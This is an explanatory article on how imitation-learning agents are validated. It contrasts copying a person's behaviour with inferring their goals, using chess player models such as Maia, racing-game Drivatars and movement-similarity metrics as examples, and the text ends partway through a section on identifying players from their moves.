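# Inferring a person's intentions or matching their behaviour: how learned agents are validated

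## Copying what a person does and inferring what they want

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that chooses actions, learns to act as a demonstrator did. Engineers train robots and driving software this way from recordings of people. The same approach produces chess programs that play like a particular player and language models that answer questions as a particular person would. Inverse reinforcement learning, a related field, uses the same kind of recording to estimate what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. An agent can copy a person closely without representing the person's goal, so a good score for copying does not show whether the agent represents that goal.

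A woman who walks to the shop through the park may like parks. She may also have taken that path on her first day in the neighbourhood and never thought about it again, or she may not know that a side street is quicker. An agent trained on a month of her walks can predict tomorrow's walk equally well in all of these cases, because the prediction depends only on the route.

Some London Underground commuters took the same route every day because they did not know of a better one, so their regular journeys were not reliable evidence of what they preferred. *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (Larcom, Rauch and Willems, 2015) examined a two-day strike in February 2014 that closed 171 of the network's 270 stations for at least part of its length. It used travel-card records to follow 6,946 people who had made exactly the same morning journey on all ten working days before the strike. A week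 after the stations reopened, the share travelling by a different route was 5.4 percentage points higher among commuters who had departed from their usual journey during the strike than among the rest. That comparison includes everyone who changed route on the strike days, for whatever reason. Counting only people whose usual entry or exit station had closed reduces the gap to 2.6 points, though the researchers regard this as an underestimate because it misses people whose interchange station had closed. The effect was stronger in areas where the Tube map distorts distances more.

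### Policies, rewards and planners

A *state* is the situation a person is in, such as standing at the park gate, and an *action* is something the person can do there. A *policy*, usually written π(a|s), is a rule that gives the probability of each action a in each state s. A *reward function*, R(s, a), is a numerical score for states and actions that represents what an agent is trying to achieve. In chess, for example, the reward is simply 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, as Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

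Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use the term *planner* for what turns a person's goals into behaviour. The planner is a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy π, so that p(R) = π. It contains all of the person's rationality, irrationality and bias. A perfect planner picks whatever actions earn the most reward over time, while a real person's planner includes forgetting, misjudging distances and giving in to temptation.

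In these terms, the walker's possible reasons are different pairs of reward and planner that all produce the same policy. If she likes parks, her reward function includes a score for greenery, and her planner may be faultless. If she has never heard of the side street, her reward may depend only on reaching the shop quickly, while her planner works from an incomplete map. Habit is also part of the planner, since she repeats an old choice without reconsidering it.

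What a person knows can change what their route implies about their preferences. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) describes a walker who passes a Chinese restaurant and a Mexican one, goes on to the room with a Japanese restaurant, then turns back and eats at the Chinese one. The walker cannot see whether the Japanese restaurant is open before reaching its room. The path fits a strong preference for Japanese food, with Chinese second, if the Japanese restaurant is closed, but fits no strong preference if it is open.

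Human observers recognise this ambiguity. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) reports an experiment in which 31 people saw a map of a walker who heads for a vegetarian café but turns aside to eat at a doughnut shop, although another doughnut shop was closer to where he started. Some wrote that he did not know about the nearer shop, others that he liked the farther one better, and others that he gave in to temptation as he passed it. In a further experiment, 50 people saw three trips, two ending at the doughnut shop and one at the café. Of these subjects, 54% judged that the walker preferred the café, and a model that allowed for temptation gave that conclusion a probability of 59%. The human figure had a margin of error of seven points, so it is consistent with an even split. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people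 do not simply infer preference from the most frequent choice than that they agree the walker preferred the café.

### Behavioural cloning

The most direct form of imitation learning is *behavioural cloning*, which treats the recordings as a prediction exercise: given the state, predict the demonstrator's next action. Where the actions are discrete, training minimises the *negative log-likelihood* (NLL),

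L(π) = average of −log π(a|s) over the recorded pairs (s, a).

The loss is small when the policy gave high probability to what the person did. Suppose the walker took the park on 90 of 100 recorded mornings and the main road on the other ten. Using natural logarithms, a policy that gives the park a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.33, and an even split has a loss of 0.69. A policy that gives the park 0.99 has a loss of 0.47, because it gave such low probability to the road she took on ten mornings. The loss is lowest at 0.9, whether she takes the park because she loves trees or because she has never looked at a street map.

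The formula contains no term for a goal. *Ratatouille* (2025), a study of robots that navigate among pedestrians, says that the task's objectives stay implicit in the demonstrated behaviour, and the hope is that a robot which reliably reproduces expert-like actions will also behave like the expert overall. This is a good trade-off for many purposes. It is far easier to show a robot how firmly to hold a wet cup, an example from *Physical AI* (2026), than to write down a score for it.

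The known weakness of copying behaviour is that training covers only the states the demonstrator visited. In *Learning from Observation*, Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025) call the resulting policies very fragile because one wrong prediction can take the agent into a state absent from the recordings. The agent then has no data to support its next action, and its behaviour drifts further from the expert's. Collecting many demonstrations reduces the problem but takes extra work. More mornings of the walker's data would make the agent better at following her through the park, but would not give it an understanding of the park.

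### Inferring the reward

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) starts with behaviour and, given an assumed planner, estimates the reward function that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds behaviour that earns a high score. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, illustrates cloning with an agent that learns to turn right at a particular intersection. A reward function for the same drive might score arrival at the destination, and a planner would then choose the right turn as part of the route. If roadworks block the turn, the planner can find another route, but the cloned policy has learned only to turn right there.

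Rawat and Rust describe an application that resembles the walker's case. Engineers working with Google Maps data fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on it improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24%. This is strong evidence that the reward function is useful, but it does not establish whether the function can distinguish a liking for scenery from ignorance of the faster road. Several reward functions can also explain the same behaviour, a problem that has its own literature.

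An agent can also match a demonstrator's reward without matching their behaviour. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) proves that in some settings an agent can obtain the best possible reward without any data, while no amount of data would let it match a particular demonstrator's choices. For example, if every answer on an endless questionnaire counted as correct, the agent would get full marks from the start, but the demonstrator's past answers might reveal nothing about the next one. Full marks would therefore be poor evidence that the agent had learned anything about the person.

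### The planning horizon

In *Between Imitation and Intention Learning*, MacGlashan and Littman (2015) defined imitation learning as using only the features of each state and the action the expert took there. Intention learning, in their definition, also uses knowledge of what each action leads to in order to find a goal that would motivate the behaviour. They showed that the two are connected by the *planning horizon*, the number of steps a planner looks ahead when their method fits a reward function to the expert's behaviour. With a horizon of zero, the reward has to score the actions themselves, so fitting it amounts to imitation. With an unlimited horizon, the problem becomes standard IRL, and a reward placed only at the destination can be enough to explain a long route.

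One of their tests used a grid of 30 by 30 squares. Each learner saw four good routes to a blue goal square, past coloured squares that carried a heavy penalty. It then had to reach the goal from two new starting points, and from a familiar starting point with the goal moved. The entries below show the number of obstacles each learner hit.

| Learner | New start, A | New start, B | Goal moved |
|---|---|---|---|
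| Decision tree copying actions | 1 | 4 | never arrived |
| Horizon 0 | never arrived | never arrived | never arrived |
| Horizon 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Horizon 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Horizon 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Looking just one step ahead was enough to reach a goal that had moved. Longer horizons took more computation, with training time rising from 0.4 seconds at horizon 0 to 8 seconds at horizon 45. The comparison is imperfect because the learner with the longest horizon received only the type of square it stood on, while those with shorter horizons also received distances to the nearest square of each colour. There were also only three test cases.

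The true reward was flat with sudden jumps at the coloured squares, but the reward learned at horizon 6 rose smoothly towards the goal. It resembled the *value function*, the total reward an agent can still expect from each square. A planner that sees only six steps ahead needs guidance towards a distant goal, and the fitting procedure had built that guidance into the reward. Anyone who read the learned reward as a statement of what the demonstrator wanted would have mistaken this guidance for the demonstrator's goal.

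In a second test, an underpowered car sits in a valley and must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to get out. In one condition, the only demonstration began at the top of the back slope and drove straight down and out, so it never showed the rocking. Both of the learners that copied actions failed from the valley floor, while the learner with a horizon of one escaped in 147 steps. MacGlashan and Littman found that the demonstrated car had been moving slowest on the back slope, so the learned reward favoured that slope at low speeds. The agent therefore backed up, picked up speed, rolled forward, lost momentum and backed up again until it got out. It succeeded in a new situation because of an accident in the recording, since the demonstrator was trying to leave the valley and had no particular wish to be on the back slope.

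A longer horizon does not always perform better. When the demonstration did include the rocking, the learner with a horizon of zero was the fastest, taking 107 steps, compared with 134 for a horizon of one and 139 for a horizon of four. The authors suspect that the learners that looked ahead were reproducing the demonstrator's habit of backing up too far.

Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, later explained part of this pattern. They showed that the gap between the learned policy's performance and the expert's is at most the sum of two terms. The first is the error in the estimated reward, which grows with the horizon because a longer horizon allows more distinct policies, making it easier to overfit a small set of demonstrations. The second is the loss from planning less far ahead than the expert does, which shrinks as the horizon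 grows. With little data, an intermediate horizon gives the most expert-like results. The best-fitting horizon therefore does not directly measure how far ahead the person thinks, because it also depends on the amount of data.

### Style, intention and values

Suppose a chess player often overlooks a certain kind of attack and loses a knight to one. The oversight is part of the player's *style*, meaning the regularities in how a person acts that distinguish them from others, whatever causes those regularities. A faithful copy will tend to lose the knight too, which is the correct behaviour if the copy is meant to predict the player.

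*Intention* is what the person is trying to achieve in the task. Here, the player is presumably trying to win. An agent that infers this and plans better than the player keeps the knight. The inference requires assuming that the player can make mistakes, because a researcher who assumes perfect planning has to conclude that the player wanted to lose the knight.

*Values* are what the person cares about across tasks and would endorse on reflection. The player may play chess for the company, for prize money, or because a parent taught them, and neither the copy nor the agent that plays to win represents that reason. A grandparent may give up a knight on purpose to keep a child interested, and the record of moves could look the same as if they had lost it by mistake.

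*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review, found values, goals and preferences used interchangeably in the research literature as targets for AI systems. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argued for separating them, because an agent may act differently depending on whether it follows a person's intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, or their values. Intentions can be misinformed, and people act on preferences that harm them. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) mentions a common view that values are what people really care about and goals are strategies for pursuing them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) holds that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so preferences are informative about values but only as proxies.

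Evans and colleagues give the example of a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model that accurately predicts when this person will smoke may still be wrong about what they value. Gabriel argues more broadly that because people can be mistaken in what they do and believe, no amount of data about their choices can by itself settle what an AI system ought to do. This ethical argument leaves open how much an agent can infer about a person's intention in a particular task from a record of their behaviour.

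The danger in that narrower problem is a *behavioural proxy*, a pattern that matches the person's goal on the recorded data but differs from it elsewhere. "Go through the park" is a proxy for the walker's goal if all she wants is to reach the shop quickly. Both lead to the same walk on every recorded morning, so recording more mornings of the same kind cannot show which one the agent has learned. If a friend shows her the side street and she takes it from then on, an agent that has learned only the route will still predict that she goes through the park. Anyone who claims that an agent has learned a person's goal therefore has to work out, before collecting more data, which observation would differ if the agent had learned only a proxy.

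## Fitting an agent to one particular player

*Player modelling* means building computational models of how people, or one person, play a game. Much of this work uses chess because the records are plentiful and precise. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, reported almost 100 million games a month on Lichess, an open-source chess website where some people have played tens of thousands of games each. Chess programs are also much stronger than any human, so researchers can use them to measure how good each move was. To fit an agent to one player, researchers usually start with a model of players in general and then adjust it to that player's games.

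### Predicting moves from a position and a rating

A chess *rating* is a number that estimates a player's strength from their results. On Lichess, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about 75% of the time. A *population model* takes a position and a rating as input and gives a probability for each legal move. Training it is behavioural cloning with many demonstrators at once, and minimises

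L(θ) = average of −log π(a | s, r; θ) over the recorded moves,

where s is the position, a is the move played, r is the player's rating and θ stands for the network's *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. The usual score is *move-matching accuracy*, the share of positions in which the model's most probable move is the one the person played.

Maia, from 2020, consists of nine separate networks, each trained on players at one rating level between 1100 and 1900. Maia-2, from 2024, is a single network that contains a *vector*, a list of learned numbers, for each of 11 rating groups. Switching vectors changes the predicted moves without changing the other parameters. This later let researchers model an individual simply by replacing a group's vector with one for that person.

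*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which takes as input the current position, the seven before it and both players' ratings. It represents each rating as a mixture of a "weak" vector, placed at 0, and a "strong" one, placed at 5000, so a rating of 1500 is 70% weak and 30% strong. The largest version matched 57.1% of human moves, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the nearest Maia network. The test used 884,049 positions that other researchers had collected to test a rival model, Allie. They come from blitz games, in which each player has only a few minutes, and exclude the first ten moves and anything after a player's clock first falls below 30 seconds.

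*Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) points out that even the same player will not always choose the same move in the same position. No model could therefore match a player's moves 100% of the time.

Maia-2 and Maia-3 also have an output that predicts the result of the game. This is the closest they come to representing a goal, since players usually want to win. The move and result outputs share most of the network, so information about who is winning may affect the predicted move. However, training rewards the network for matching the human move whether or not that move improves the player's chances.

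### Fine-tuning the whole network

*Fine-tuning* means continuing to train an existing network on new data. McIlroy-Young and colleagues made a separate copy of Maia for each of 400 players and trained it on that person's games, minimising

L(θ) = average of −log π(a | s; θ) over the positions that player faced.

Training could change every parameter in the copy. The researchers also tried keeping the parameters in some layers fixed, but this made the predictions worse. They started every copy from the Maia network for players rated 1900, because the starting level made little difference to the result.

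The personalised networks matched 4 to 5 percentage points more moves than the nearest Maia, measured on games kept out of training and ignoring the first ten *plies* (a ply is one move by one player). The researchers had expected individual differences to be too faint for a gain of this size. The gain depended heavily on how much the person had played:

| Games played by the person | Nearest Maia | Personalised network |
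|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| 30,000 | 52.0% | 56.7% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

With 1,000 games, personalisation made the predictions worse, probably because the network overfitted a small sample. Later papers often cite 5,000 games as the minimum for this method. The training sets were smaller than their labels suggest, though. Players in the 5,000-game group contributed a median of 2,432 games to training. The requirement is still demanding, since Tang and colleagues estimate that 5,000 games would take about 1,000 hours to play and that fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played that many.

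By ply 30, almost none of the test positions had appeared in training, yet the personalised networks were still ahead. Memorised openings therefore don't fully explain the improvement, even though people often repeat the same first moves.

Most of what these networks predict is common to players of similar strength. In the 20,000-game group, Maia matched 52.4% of moves without any information about the individual, and training on thousands of the player's own games added four points. Rating contributes only part of that 52.4%, because the position alone often makes one move obvious. Among the players used to tune the method, accuracy for those with at least 20,000 games fell 4.4 points when the Maia for players rated 1100 replaced the one nearest their rating, and rose 5.6 points with personalisation. For someone with a very long record, personal data can matter about as much as correcting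 a badly wrong rating.

Some of the gain from fine-tuning on one player may also come from learning habits that other players share. Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Masters*, tested for this with ten grandmasters, the highest-ranked class of chess players. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a small chess language model for each grandmaster, computing the loss only on that player's moves. Accuracy rose by 0 to 4.7 points, with an average of 2.0. They then tested each model on the other grandmasters' games. On a given grandmaster's games, that player's own model was on average only 1.7 points more accurate than the other nine, so part of the improvement came from training on grandmaster games of any kind. For Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, the other models were slightly more accurate than his own.

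### Predicting a player's mistakes

The personalised Maia networks also predicted bad moves better than the unpersonalised ones did. McIlroy-Young and colleagues graded each move by how much it reduced the player's estimated chance of winning, compared with the best move available. Both kinds of network predicted good moves more accurately than bad ones, but the personalised networks were more accurate at every grade, including serious blunders. They could also identify a player from blunders alone.

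This shows that the networks learned more about each person than how well they play, since mistakes are partly specific to the player. But a network can copy a mistake, such as overlooking an attack that costs a knight, without representing what the player was trying to do. Position evaluations from outside the network determined which moves counted as mistakes.

The researchers suggest using both kinds of model for coaching. If the personalised network gives a blunder a much higher probability than the population model does, the blunder is probably a habit of that player that others at the same level avoid. Such a coach would be useful, but the programmer would have to supply the assumption that the student wants to win.

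### Learning a vector for each player

Tang and colleagues wanted a method that would work for people with short records. Their system, Maia4All, starts from Maia-2 and replaces the vector for a rating group with one for an individual. It has two training stages. In the first, the researchers selected *prototypes*, players with long records spread evenly across the rating groups, and trained the whole network together with a vector for each prototype:

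L(φ, E) = average of −log π(a | s, eᵢ; φ) over the prototypes' positions.

Here eᵢ is the vector for player i, E is the full set of these vectors and φ is everything else in the network. This stage makes the network more responsive to differences between individuals. In the second stage, φ stays frozen at its new values φ′, and training adjusts only the vector e of one new player:

L(e) = average of −log π(a | s, e; φ′) over the new player's positions.

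The starting value of e matters when there is little data. A separate network takes the new player's moves as input and estimates which prototypes they resemble. The new player's vector e starts as a weighted average of the closest prototypes' vectors, and training then adjusts it.

The test used 110 players who were not in the training data. The following results are for 800 positions per player, or about 20 games.

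| Method | Move-matching accuracy |
|---|---|
| Maia-2, no personal data | 51.46% |
| Player vector added to the original Maia-2 | 51.89% |
| Player vector after the prototype stage, starting from the player's rating | 52.49% |
| Player vector after the prototype stage, starting from similar players | 53.22% |

The full method gained about 1.8 points, the same as whole-network fine-tuning gained for people in the 5,000-game group, although the players and starting models were different. Much of the improvement came from other people's data. Before any training on the new player's moves, a vector averaged from similar prototypes scored 51.67%, compared with 50.08% for a rating-based vector in the same network. Accuracy rose only slowly with more data, reaching 53.65% with 500 games.

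Adjusting the whole network helps only if there are enough examples to set its many parameters. With 20 games, it lowered accuracy to 52.97%, so freezing the network worked better. With 500 games, adjusting the whole network was slightly better, at 53.95%.

Tang and colleagues say they aim to learn "a flawed, human value function". Their loss functions do not require one, since the player's vector can be any list of numbers that makes the predicted moves match the played ones. The vector might partly reflect a liking for sharp attacks, a weakness in endgames or a favourite opening, and the training does not separate these.

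Other researchers have modelled elite players in the same way. *Amadeus* (2026) models eight grandmasters on a frozen network, either by replacing the rating vector with a trained vector of 128 numbers or by using a style vector to raise and lower the scores of candidate moves. Because the frozen network learned from players of many strengths, the system also adjusts its choices using the chess engine Stockfish. Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, gave Maia-2 a vector for each of several historical champions and added a limited search through possible continuations. They also criticise move-matching accuracy because it penalises natural variation in human play.

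### Adding a small style correction

Once an engine is part of the system, a better prediction may come from the engine and have nothing to do with the person. Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, measured the two contributions separately. Matilda begins with a frozen, medium-sized version of Maia-3, which gives each move a score, ℓ(a). A second network, the *re-ranker*, compares the 16 most probable moves, using engine evaluations where they are available, and adds a correction δ(a) to each:

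π(a | s) = exp(ℓ(a) + δ(a)) / Σ exp(ℓ(b) + δ(b)), summing over all legal moves b.

The correction is zero for every other move. Training the re-ranker minimises the negative log-likelihood of the human moves while Maia-3 stays frozen. Carlson then froze the re-ranker too and trained a vector of 32 numbers for each player and a small shared layer that feeds the vector into the re-ranker. For a player added later, only the 32 numbers change. Maia-3 already receives the player's rating, so the vector should mostly capture how the player differs from others at that rating.

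On about 1.56 million decisions by players rated 2500 or more, the re-ranker reduced the prediction error by 2.5%, and the personal vectors reduced it by a further 0.4%. The vectors raised the typical probability given to the move played from about 34.3% to 34.4%. They barely changed how often the top prediction was correct, and 38.5% of players got no benefit from their own vector. The re-ranker's largest gain, 21.9%, was for players rated above 3000. Carlson compared results with and without engine evaluations and attributes the gains at this level to the engine.

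Personal vectors reduced the error more for weaker players. Across 3,922 club players, the average reduction was 1.1%, ranging from 0.3% for those rated 2250–2500 to 1.4% for those rated 1000–1250. Weaker players choose among a wider range of moves, so individual habits can make more difference. For players rated 2500 and above, the benefit was greatest in the first ten plies and on quiet pawn moves and castling, which suggests that much of it reflects players' preferred openings. The benefit disappeared when players had less than ten seconds left.

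Even the gain for club players may not be entirely personal. When Carlson fitted vectors to new players, using ten decisions from each player made predictions worse, about 60 were enough to break even, and 500 reduced the error by 0.94%. But giving a new player the average vector of others in the same 250-point rating band reduced the error by 0.81% without using any of that player's decisions. This suggests that most of the improvement came from correcting Maia-3's predictions for the whole band.

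The gains from Matilda and from whole-network fine-tuning are hard to compare because they are measured differently, and because a vector of 32 numbers can store much less about a person than a complete network can. Maia-3 is also a stronger starting point, with access to the previous seven positions, so it may already predict some choices that an older model could predict only by learning the player's habits.

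Matilda contains something that stands for a goal, because the engine evaluates how much each move helps to win. That goal comes from the rules of chess and is the same for every player, while the part of Matilda that is specific to the person contains no goal. The shared goal improves prediction when people find strong moves. On decisions by players rated 2800 or more, the error fell by 34.5% when the person played the engine's first choice and rose by 3.8% when they did not.

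### Personas and controllable agents

Game designers often want automatic players to test a new level, and may have no recordings of anyone playing it. A *procedural persona* is an agent that represents a type of player through a *utility function*, which does the same job as a reward function. *Automated Playtesting with Procedural Personas through MCTS with Evolved Heuristics* (2018) used personas such as a Runner and a Completionist in the dungeon game MiniDungeons 2. Designers write the utility function, and an evolutionary algorithm then improves how the agent searches for good moves. On most maps, each persona outperformed the others at its own priority.

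These agents have an explicit goal, but it is the designer's idea of what a kind of player wants, not one inferred from a person. Different goals also do not guarantee different behaviour. In *Playtesting* (2021), three personas, a Monster Killer, a Treasure Collector and a Completionist, performed exactly the same actions when they had no technique to encourage exploration, so nobody could have identified the personas from recordings alone. *Playtesting* also proposes *developing personas*, whose priorities change during a game, and notes that inverse reinforcement learning could estimate the utility functions from human play.

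Cilan and Özgövde (2025) note in *UBCL* that when personas differ in their reward weights, a designer who wanted to imitate a known person would need to find out that person's weights. Their agent avoids this by using a *behaviour vector*, a set of statistics such as how aggressive or cooperative a player has been so far. At each step of a two-against-two arena game, the agent receives its current vector and a target vector, and earns reward for reducing the distance between them. It trains on randomly chosen targets without human data. To imitate someone, a designer would calculate the target from that person's games, and one game could be enough.

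The agent's goal, in the technical sense, is to produce certain statistics. If a person attacks often to protect a weaker teammate, the agent will try to attack equally often whether or not the teammate needs help. The agent was most accurate on statistics about scoring, and less accurate on those about cooperation and movement.

*UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) offers a different form of control in chess, through written prompts. A prompt can specify a rating or opening, and a trained add-on adjusts the moves of a frozen chess network to fit. Training again consists of predicting human moves. Neither the prompt nor the loss describes what a particular player hopes to achieve.

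### Drivatars

The best-known commercial example is the Drivatar, the computer-controlled driver in Microsoft's Forza racing games. The first version, on the original Xbox, used a neural network to learn the lines a player drove around a track, according to the gaming news site Dexerto. Later versions ran on Microsoft's servers, so players could race against their friends' Drivatars. Xbox Wire's *Forza Horizon 2*, on Microsoft's news site, says that some Drivatars braked earlier or cornered more sharply than others, and that the system in this game focused on aggression and willingness to take shortcuts.

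The designers did not try to represent drivers' reasons. In an interview reported by Operation Sports, Dan Greenawalt, the series' game director, gave the example of "check braking", in which a driver brakes in front of a rival. He said the system does not need to know what the manoeuvre is; if 300,000 of a million people do it, the system learns that people do it and where. Xbox Wire reports in a promotional article that Drivatars began finding their own cross-country shortcuts, but does not explain how. They may have been pursuing a faster time, but a system trained on players who leave the road could produce the same result by imitation.

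Faithful copying became a problem because many players drove badly. Players who crashed into others produced Drivatars that did the same. Gamer Matters' *AI Drivatars In New Forza Motorsport Won’t Learn How To Drive Like* (2023) quotes Chris Esaki, creative director of the 2023 *Forza Motorsport*, as saying that the team had "ripped it all out". Greenawalt explained in an interview carried by Readly (2023) that the new game uses machine learning to train the Drivatar to control a car, and an optimiser to work out the lines it follows. Turn 10 Studios' *Changes to Drivatar AI Coming in Forza Motorsport Update 20* (2025) describes running thousands of simulated laps for each track layout and type of car to find a fast line.

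The new Drivatars therefore have a clear objective, to drive fast, but the developers chose it. On one track, the new system was 13 seconds faster than the hardest opponent in an earlier game. A friend's Drivatar still has the friend's car design and driver suit, but it no longer learns from the friend's driving.

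## Measuring how closely an agent's behaviour matches a person's

Researchers who fit an agent to one player usually report move-matching accuracy. They also use other measures, some of them stricter, in which the agent may have to reproduce the person's mix of actions, act on its own from start to finish, resemble the person more than it resembles thousands of others, or convince a human judge. An agent can do well on all of these measures without representing the person's goal.

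### Scoring recorded actions

If a walker takes the route through the park on 90 of 100 mornings, an agent that always predicts the park has a move-matching accuracy of 90%. A good score shows that the agent can predict the person's most likely action in situations the person has reached. An agent can score well without representing the person's goal, since a table listing the usual move for each past position would also do so wherever positions recur.

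Some matches give no information about the individual. Frisoni and colleagues point out that a player can't show a style in a chess position with only one correct move. People also differ in how predictable they are, so a score of 60% could be poor for one person and excellent for another. In *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale*, Omi, Caccia and colleagues (2025) adapted one chess network to 47,864 Lichess players, and its accuracy ranged from 45% for some players to 69% for others.

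Negative log-likelihood also penalises misplaced confidence, so an agent that scores well has captured both the person's favourite choice and how often they depart from it. Much of the improvement from personalising an agent can still come from memorised openings. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that personalising Maia reduced its prediction error from 2.40 to 0.92 in opening positions, but only from 2.15 to 1.95 after the opening. They call these figures perplexity, which is the exponential of the negative log-likelihood, but perplexity can't fall below 1, so the figures are probably on a logarithmic scale.

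*CHSM8* (2026) introduces a chess model that follows written descriptions of a player or style. To check the likelihood scores, the paper compares the model's error on the same moves with the right description, a description from another game, and no description. If the wrong description helped as much as the right one, the improvement would have nothing to do with the player described.

### Comparing distributions of actions

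One agent can match a person's overall mix of actions better than another, yet predict her individual actions less accurately. Suppose a person walks through the park on 90% of mornings and along the main road on the rest. An agent that always takes the park matches her on 90% of mornings. An agent that chooses at random, taking the park 90% of the time, matches her on only 82%, because its trips along the main road rarely fall on the same days as hers. Over a year, though, the random agent's mix of routes is about the same as hers, while the other agent never uses the main road.

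The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* measures the difference between two such mixes. It compares each distribution, P and Q, with their average, M = ½(P + Q):

JSD(P‖Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M),

where KL(P‖M) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/M(x)), summing over the possible actions x. The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The unvarying agent has a divergence of about 0.05 from the walker, and the random agent has a divergence of 0. A low divergence shows that the agent does the same things as the person in the same proportions, which in this case takes nothing more than a weighted coin.

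In May 2026, Sogliuzzo and colleagues used this divergence to assess their imitations of 16 twentieth-century chess champions, including Capablanca, Fischer and Kasparov. They compared the original Maia-2, the version with a vector for each champion, and that version with a limited *Monte Carlo tree search* added. The search ran 100 simulations per move and discarded moves that the network gave a probability below 1%. Because it favoured moves with better predicted results, it added the same explicit goal of winning to every champion's imitation.

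To calculate the divergence, the researchers represented each move as 2,304 numbers describing the board before and after it. A neural network compressed these to 128 numbers, and another procedure reduced those to a point on a plane. The researchers divided the plane into a 15-by-15 grid and counted the moves in each cell. They then took the moves each model made in positions from the champion's test games and compared their counts with those from the champion's training games.

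| Source of the moves | Moves matched | Divergence from the champion's training games |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-2 | 45.0% | 0.159 |
| Maia-2 with a vector for the champion | 45.5% | 0.141 |
| The same model with search | 26.3% | 0.101 |
| The champion's own test games | – | 0.046 |

Adding search made the model much worse at predicting the champion's moves but brought its overall mix of moves closer to the champion's. Sogliuzzo and colleagues suggest that search may steer the model towards the kinds of move the champion tended to make, even when the exact move differs. They also warn that part of the improvement may come from smoothing by the search and the data compression rather than from greater fidelity to the champion's style.

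That warning is worth taking seriously because the models without search always played their most probable move, like the agent that always takes the park, so anything that added variety might have reduced the divergence. Sampling moves from the personalised model's own probabilities, without search, would test this. Compressing every move into 225 cells can also hide differences between moves.

The 0.046 baseline shows how much a champion's games differ from one another. No champion's two sets of games differed by more than 0.069, while the smallest divergence between two champions was 0.101. The measure can therefore distinguish these players, although some of the differences may reflect the eras in which they played. But the models with search also had an average divergence of 0.101, so a typical imitation was about as far from its own champion as the two most similar champions were from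 each other. The researchers did not report how close each imitation came to the other 15 champions. Without that comparison, the improvement could mean that search made the model more like Fischer, or just more like strong players in general.

A grid that pools all positions can also give a good score to an agent that does the right things at the wrong times. *Playstyle metrics* can reduce this problem by comparing behaviour in similar situations. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (Lin, 2025) proposes a general metric that groups game situations into discrete states and compares two players' actions in the same state. Lin applied playstyle measures to racing games, Atari games and identifying 200 Go players. He describes playstyle as a projection of an agent's beliefs, values and intentions. However, comparing actions cannot recover these, because players with different beliefs may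 act alike.

Other playstyle measures use features that a person can interpret. Omi and colleagues ran models of five chess players on 131,072 positions and used the engine Stockfish to measure how each chosen move changed features such as the danger to a king. They interpret the average change in each feature as the emphasis a player places on it. But a player whose moves often increase the danger to a king may enjoy attacking, or may have learned an opening that leads to such positions.

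### Rollouts

In a rollout, the agent chooses its own actions, so its mistakes affect the situations it faces next. Researchers can compare its whole path with a person's and check whether it completes the task. A good match shows that the agent keeps behaving like the person over a sequence of its own actions, which a score on separate recorded positions cannot show.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, tested agents controlling a simulated hand that had to open a door, hammer a nail, twirl a pen or move a ball. One of their measures, *dynamic time warping*, stretches or compresses two sequences to find the best alignment between them, so a slow and a fast version of the same movement can still match. They converted the resulting distance, d, into a score:

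score = 1 − (d_agent − d_human) / (d_random − d_human).

A score of 1 means that the agent is as close to the human recordings as those recordings are to one another, and 0 means that it is no closer than an agent acting at random. The paper's method, MAQ, builds a library of short movements from human recordings and uses reinforcement learning to choose among them. IQL and RLPD are two reinforcement learning algorithms. The hammering results show that an agent's similarity to people and its success at the task can differ widely.

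| Agent | Similarity of actions to a person's | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.47 | 0% |
| RLPD | 0.37 | 100% |
| MAQ with IQL | 0.92 | 0% |
| MAQ with RLPD | 0.94 | 56% |

In the hammer task, the agent that combined MAQ with IQL moved very much like a person but never completed the task, while RLPD always completed it but moved much less like a person. A high similarity score therefore doesn't show that an agent can achieve the person's goal. Success doesn't show that the agent inferred the goal from the person either, because the task's reward came from the environment. The similarity scores are also somewhat uncertain, since each task had only 25 human recordings and the researchers kept about a tenth of them for testing.

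### Identifying the player

*Behavioural stylometry* means identifying a person from their decisions alone. McIlroy-Young and colleagues took 100 games played by one of their 400 players, ran all 400 personalised Maia models on them, and chose the model that predicted the most moves correctly. This method identified the right player 98% of the time, compared with 0.25% for a random guess. Accuracy fell when they used fewer games or left out the early moves.

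| Games available | All moves | After ply 10 | After ply 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86% | 47% | 11% |
| 30 | 94% | 81% | 26% |
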